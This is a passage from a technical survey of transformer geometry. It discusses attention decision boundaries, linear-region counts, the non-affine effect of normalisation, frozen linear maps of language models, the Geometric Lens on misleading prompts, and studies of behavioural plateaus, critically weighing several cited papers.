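where N is the number of tokens and D is the greatest distance from the winner's value to any other value. In the two-token example with q = 1 and τ = 1, the limit is 0.27 and the actual distance is 0.24.

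The factor N − 1 matters in long texts. With 1,000 tokens and τ = 1, a winner that leads each of the others by 5 has about 148 times the weight of any single rival, but only 13% of the total, because there are 999 rivals. The lead would have to be about 11.5 to bring the limit down to 1% of D. A head that focuses on one token may have a lead this large, but a head that spreads its attention widely will not. The diagram shows which token has the largest weight in both cases.

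### Curved walls and jumps

So far the keys have been fixed. In self-attention, the form that language models use, both the queries and the keys come from the input. The score between tokens i and j is

(x_i W_Q) · (x_j W_K)

which multiplies one part of the input by another. A tie between two scores is therefore generally a quadratic equation in the input, and Su and Liu note that their diagram of query space does not carry over to the space of whole texts.

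A circle appears in the simplest case with two-dimensional hidden vectors. Let the queries, keys and values all equal the hidden vectors, and let the second token attend to the first and to itself. The two scores are x₂ · x₁ and x₂ · x₂. If x₁ is fixed at (2, 0) and x₂ = (a, b), the scores tie where

2a = a² + b²

This is a circle of radius 1 around (1, 0). With sharp attention, the second token copies the first when x₂ is inside the circle and copies itself when x₂ is outside. The outside region is not convex, since it contains (1, 2) and (1, −2) but not their midpoint. As x₂ crosses the circle outward at (1, 1), the output jumps from (2, 0) to (1, 1).

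Jumps also affect decision boundaries. In a ReLU network, the predicted class can change only where the two highest logits tie. When a hidden vector jumps, the logits can jump with it, so one class can replace another without any tie. A method that looks for ties would miss this part of the boundary.

If attention is sharp and the model has no normalisation, the walls do not become more complicated in shape with depth. Within a region where no ReLU or attention choice changes, every hidden vector is an affine function of the input, so later ReLU walls are flat and later attention walls are quadratic. At ordinary temperatures, this argument fails at the first attention layer because the attention weights vary smoothly with the input.

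### Counting regions in the sharp limit

Tropical geometry, which earlier researchers used to study ReLU networks, applies to sharp attention because softmax turns into a maximum as the temperature falls. Su and Liu use it to count linear regions. A single attention head divides the space into at most N cells, one per token. A layer usually has several heads, each with its own diagram, and laying H diagrams on top of one another gives at most N^H combinations. For L layers and hidden vectors with d entries, the largest possible number of regions grows like

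N^(L · min(H, d − 1))

when N increases and everything else stays fixed. With one layer, eight heads and large d, doubling the length of the text multiplies this expression by 256. With a single head, it only doubles.

The proof that a transformer can reach this rate uses folding, as the classic result for ReLU networks does. Attention moves many separate boxes to the same place, and the ReLU block stretches that place to the original size so the next layer can divide it again. This requires specially chosen weights. ReLU networks with random weights have far fewer regions than the maximum possible, so the formula is a poor guide to how many regions a trained transformer would have.

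It also holds only for a simplified model with zero temperature and no normalisation, in which only one token's vector varies while the keys of the surrounding text stay fixed. At any positive temperature, the regions are not linear.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks* (2026) obtains a lower bound in another way. It shows that transformers can approximate maxout networks, whose neurons each output the largest of several affine functions, and uses the number of regions in the approximated network as the bound for the transformer. This bound measures how complicated a function a transformer can approximate, but it doesn't provide a partition that could be used to explain a given transformer.

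The sharp limit is also easy to misread. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, claim that sharp attention computes

the maximum over tokens j of (score_j + value_j)

Their proof correctly shows that the output approaches the value of the token with the highest score, but then equates that value with the maximum of score plus value over all tokens. If the scores are 1 and 0 and the values are 0 and 5, the highest-scoring token's value is 0, while the maximum sum is 5. Su and Liu distinguish the two. Their tropical formula for the values belongs to an auxiliary model in which the values change exponentially with temperature, and they state that ordinary attention only selects a value.

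The error undermines Alpay and Senturk's main conclusion, that stacked attention layers search for the path through the tokens with the highest total score. They connect this search to step-by-step reasoning. In their example, a direct link to token 3 scores 5, and a route through token 1 has two links that score 4 each. The route through token 1 is better, with a total of 8, but sharp attention at token 3 compares only the links that arrive there, so it picks the direct one.

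### Why normalisation is not piecewise affine

Most language models rescale the hidden vector before each attention or MLP block. RMSNorm divides it by the root mean square of its entries, while layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the entries and then divides by their standard deviation. Most versions also multiply each entry by a learned constant, which does not affect the argument here.

RMSNorm is not affine on any region, however small. Its outputs all have the same length, so they lie on a sphere, which contains no straight segments. An affine map sends a straight segment to a straight segment or a single point, so RMSNorm could be affine on a region only if it were constant there, and it is not constant on any region. For example, it sends (1, 0) to (1.41, 0) and (0, 1) to (0, 1.41). An affine map that did this would send their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), to (0.71, 0.71), but RMSNorm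 sends it to (1, 1). For vectors with three or more entries, layer normalisation is not affine on any region either, for the same reason.

Normalisation bends the walls of later neurons. Write r(x) for the number that RMSNorm divides by. A neuron that receives the normalised vector switches where

w · x / r(x) + b = 0, or w · x + b · r(x) = 0

If b is zero, the wall is flat, because dividing by a positive number doesn't change a sign. Many current models have no biases, so their first MLP block would keep flat walls if its neurons were ReLUs and no attention came before it. The next block would not. Within one cell of the first block, the hidden vector becomes x + Ax / r(x), and a neuron in the next block switches where

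r(x) · (w · x) + w · Ax = 0

which is generally curved.

Su and Liu leave normalisation out of their exact model for this reason. They note that the step becomes affine if r is a fixed number instead of a function of the input.

### A linear map for one input

Holding such numbers fixed is the idea behind a method that applies to whole language models. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, runs a model on a text and freezes three things at the values they take there, which are the divisors in the normalisation layers, the gates in the activation functions and the weights in the attention layers. A gate is the factor that multiplies u, such as Φ(u) in GELU. What remains is linear, so the final hidden vector is a sum with one matrix per input token:

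y = J₀x₀ + J₁x₁ + … + J_k x_k

In 64-bit arithmetic, the method reproduced the output with a relative error below 10⁻¹³ for models as large as Qwen 3 14B. It requires no training, but the model's linear layers must have no biases. Computing the matrices for a text of eight tokens took 10 to 20 seconds.

The map is exact only for the text it came from. For example, if we write x² as x · x and freeze the first factor at 3, we get the map 3x, which equals x² at x = 3 but not at nearby values.

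| Map taken at x = 3 | Value at 3 | Prediction at 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen map, 3x | 9 | 9.3 |
| Slope alone, 6x | 18 | 18.6 |
| Tangent, 6x − 9 | 9 | 9.6 |
| True function, x² | 9 | 9.61 |

The frozen map has the right value at 3 but the wrong slope, so it becomes inaccurate as soon as x moves. The tangent has the right slope but needs an added constant to give the right value. Golden compares the frozen matrices with the model's ordinary derivatives multiplied by the input, and finds that the derivatives do not reproduce the output. The second row shows the same failure, which comes from the missing constant.

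Inside a cell of a ReLU network without biases, each gate stays fixed at 0 or 1, so the frozen map, the slope and the tangent are all the same matrix. That matrix gives both the output and its response to small changes in the input, whereas a frozen map of a language model gives only the output.

Golden acknowledges this limit by calling the map "pointwise" linear. An earlier version, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), had a more optimistic title, but it already warns that a short distance away the map "will be extremely different". It adds that this may matter less for language models, because their inputs are separate tokens and not points that can move gradually. That is fair if the only aim is to describe one prediction. But predicting the effect of changing "Marin" to "Oakland" in a prompt requires moving from one token's vector to another, and all the frozen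 numbers may change along the way.

The exact match is also weaker evidence than it looks. For any input vector x and output y, the matrix

y xᵀ / ‖x‖²

turns x into y exactly, and it contains no information about how the network works. Golden's matrices do follow the network's own calculations, but even those allow more than one choice. Attention multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the input, so freezing the values instead of the weights would also keep the output unchanged. An error of 10⁻¹³ confirms that the algebra and the code are right. The case for the matrices as explanations has to come from what people can read in them or do with them.

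Each matrix for Llama 3.2 3B has about 9.4 million entries, so Golden summarises it by its singular vectors, the pairs of input and output directions that contribute most. A few pairs account for most of each matrix. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", which the model continues with "most", the input directions were close to the vectors for "bridge", "Marin" and "is", and for some words with no clear connection to the prompt. The output directions included "most" and "first". In Llama 3.1 8B, the leading directions were unintelligible in the early layers, then corresponded to general words about bridges, and in later layers to places around San Francisco.

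In a small trial, Golden also used the maps to change what models write. Golden took the map of a middle layer for "The Golden Gate", applied it to the vectors of an unrelated prompt and mixed the result into that layer. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge, and Gemma 3 12B described a made-up Broadway show called "The Golden Gate Bridge Bridge". This is some evidence, from only three examples, that the matrices carry a usable concept to other inputs. A comparison with an ordinary steering vector for the same concept would show whether the whole matrix is necessary.

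### Reading a hidden vector without its neighbours

Ma and Wolfinger's Geometric Lens freezes less of the model. It takes a token's hidden vector at some layer and runs it through the remaining layers as usual, except that the token can attend only to itself. The vocabulary token with the highest final logit is the lens's reading of the vector.

The idea comes from the case of a single token. With nothing else to attend to, its attention weight is always 1, so an attention layer reduces to

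x + x W_V W_O

where W_V produces the value and W_O carries it back into the hidden vector. This is linear. If the MLP blocks use ReLU, the whole model is then piecewise affine, and Ma and Wolfinger give each linear region the name of the token that the model would output from there. In a real text, other tokens push the hidden vector from region to region. The lens removes these pushes from the chosen layer onwards.

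Strictly speaking, the name belongs to the hidden vector, not to the region, because a decision boundary can cut through a linear region.

The formulas behind this result also leave out normalisation. RMSNorm preserves the regions that earlier layers have established, as a remark in the appendix points out, but it also makes the function curved inside those regions and can bend the walls of later layers. Even a single-token ReLU model is therefore not piecewise affine if it uses RMSNorm. This doesn't affect the lens, which runs the model's own layers and never computes a cell or a wall. For the same reason, good results from the lens are not evidence that the cells matter.

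Ma and Wolfinger tested it on prompts designed to mislead. One prompt describes an imaginary world in which Marseille and Lyon have exchanged names, and asks the model to complete a sentence about which city the Louvre is in. The right answer is still Paris, but the models usually named one of the other two cities. They used 100 facts each about Paris, London and Berlin. The table shows how often each method gave the right city, in per cent. All three lenses read the hidden vector at layer 20. The Logit Lens applies the unembedding layer to it directly, and Patchscopes inserts it into a different prompt and reads what the model writes next.

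| Model and city | Model's own answer | Logit Lens | Patchscopes | Geometric Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, Paris | 0 | 5 | 55 | 56 |
| Phi-2, London | 1 | 15 | 25 | 31 |
| Phi-2, Berlin | 0 | 0 | 13 | 49 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Paris | 3 | 7 | 9 | 25 |
| Gemma-2-2B, London | 15 | 52 | 39 | 61 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Berlin | 19 | 16 | 27 | 59 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Paris | 0 | 32 | 41 | 41 |
| Gemma-2-9B, London | 3 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
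| Gemma-2-9B, Berlin | 2 | 24 | 29 | 50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Paris | 1 | 7 | 2 | 13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, London | 2 | 19 | 3 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Berlin | 0 | 1 | 2 | 36 |

Although Ma and Wolfinger write that their lens beat both rivals in each case, it tied with Patchscopes for Paris in Gemma-2-9B, and its one-point lead in Phi-2 is too small to mean much with 100 prompts. Its advantage is clear in most of the other cases, and for Berlin it is large in all four models.

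The meaning of this advantage is less clear. Ma and Wolfinger believe that the lens reveals the model's true internal reasoning, in which the correct city appears before the misleading ones replace it. But the lens also stops the last token from attending to the two misleading names after layer 20, so it may score well because it removes the distraction, regardless of what the vector represented in the model. Blocking attention to only those two names would help separate these explanations.

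For the prompt "The capital of France is", the lens ranked "Paris" without a leading space first around layers 20 to 25, before "Paris" with a space took over. The other lenses did not show this. Ma and Wolfinger conclude that the model retrieves the fact first and the correct form later. Alternatively, the space may be missing because the later layers no longer have access to the sentence that the answer has to continue.

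Ma and Wolfinger leave testing their account with causal interventions to future work. One such test would move the hidden vector at layer 20 from the "Lyon" side of a boundary to the "Paris" side, restore normal attention and check whether the model's answer changes. The lens shows what the model would output under unusual conditions, and without such a test we don't know whether the model uses the vector the same way under normal ones.

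### Plateaus of behaviour

The stable regions that Janiak and colleagues found in language models avoid most of these difficulties. Their definition depends only on how the output responds when a hidden vector changes, so it works for any activation function and requires no changes to attention or normalisation. It is less exact, however, because it depends on a chosen threshold for how small a change in the output counts as stable.

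Janiak and colleagues followed straight paths between two prompts and also drew two-dimensional slices through the hidden vectors of three prompts in OLMo-7B. They coloured each point by how closely its output resembled each prompt's output. Before training, the colours blended gradually. During training, they separated into solid patches with increasingly sharp borders, and a few patches seemed to split. In a Qwen2 model, changing the hidden vector after the seventh layer instead of the first made the jump between patches smoother but did not remove it.

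A function can have plateaus without being divided into cells. In the two-token example with τ = 0.1, as the query moves from −1 to 1, the output stays near −1, rises quickly through zero, and then stays near 1. This is the same flat, steep, flat profile, although the function is smooth everywhere. A sharp change in behaviour is therefore not evidence of a cell boundary, though the example doesn't show that attention causes the plateaus in real models.

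Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) measured the shape of a plateau's edge in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They reason that a model that computes in superposition has to suppress the interference between features without suppressing the features themselves, so it should respond more to a push along a feature's direction than to an equal push along a mixture of features.

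One experiment used the last token's hidden vector from the second layer for each of 30 short pieces of web text. It turned each vector gradually towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and measured the change near the end of the model. The edge of the plateau was the angle at which the median change passed a threshold. For each pair of directions, the threshold was half the largest change that the less effective direction could produce alone.

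Some directions came from pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The researchers then tried mixtures of two such directions and fitted the edge with the curve

(a / a₀)^p + (b / b₀)^p = 1

Here a and b are the amounts of the two directions at the edge, and a₀ and b₀ are the amounts at which each reaches the edge alone. If p is 2, the curve is an ellipse, and no direction in the plane is special apart from differences in overall sensitivity. If p is greater than 2, a mixture of the two directions reaches the edge outside that ellipse.

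For wealth and gender in Gemma-2-9B, p was 2.40. Across six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, p was about 2.3 for directions from sentence pairs. Directions from sparse autoencoders gave smaller values, still above 2, as did directions that an optimiser had chosen for their large effect on later layers. Random directions and the directions in which the hidden vectors vary most gave values close to 2. In a toy model with known features, p was above 2 for the true directions and fell towards 2 as the researchers rotated away from them.

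These controls support the claim that some directions are special in these models, but the effect is small. If a model is equally sensitive to two directions, an even mixture of them has to go 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as far as either one alone, or about 5% further for p = 2.3.

The six models include Gemma, which Janiak and colleagues had named as an exception to their results. The two findings are compatible because the new method only requires the change to pass a threshold somewhere, so it would give an angle even if the curve had no flat part.

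The fitted curve also helps test whether plateaus have flat walls, as cells do. If each direction had its own flat wall, unaffected by the other direction, the edge would be a rectangle (infinite p), and an even mixture would have to go 41% further to reach it. The measured edge is much closer to an ellipse. However, taking the median over 30 prompts could round off corners that are sharp in each prompt, so plotting the edge for one prompt at a time would be a fairer test.
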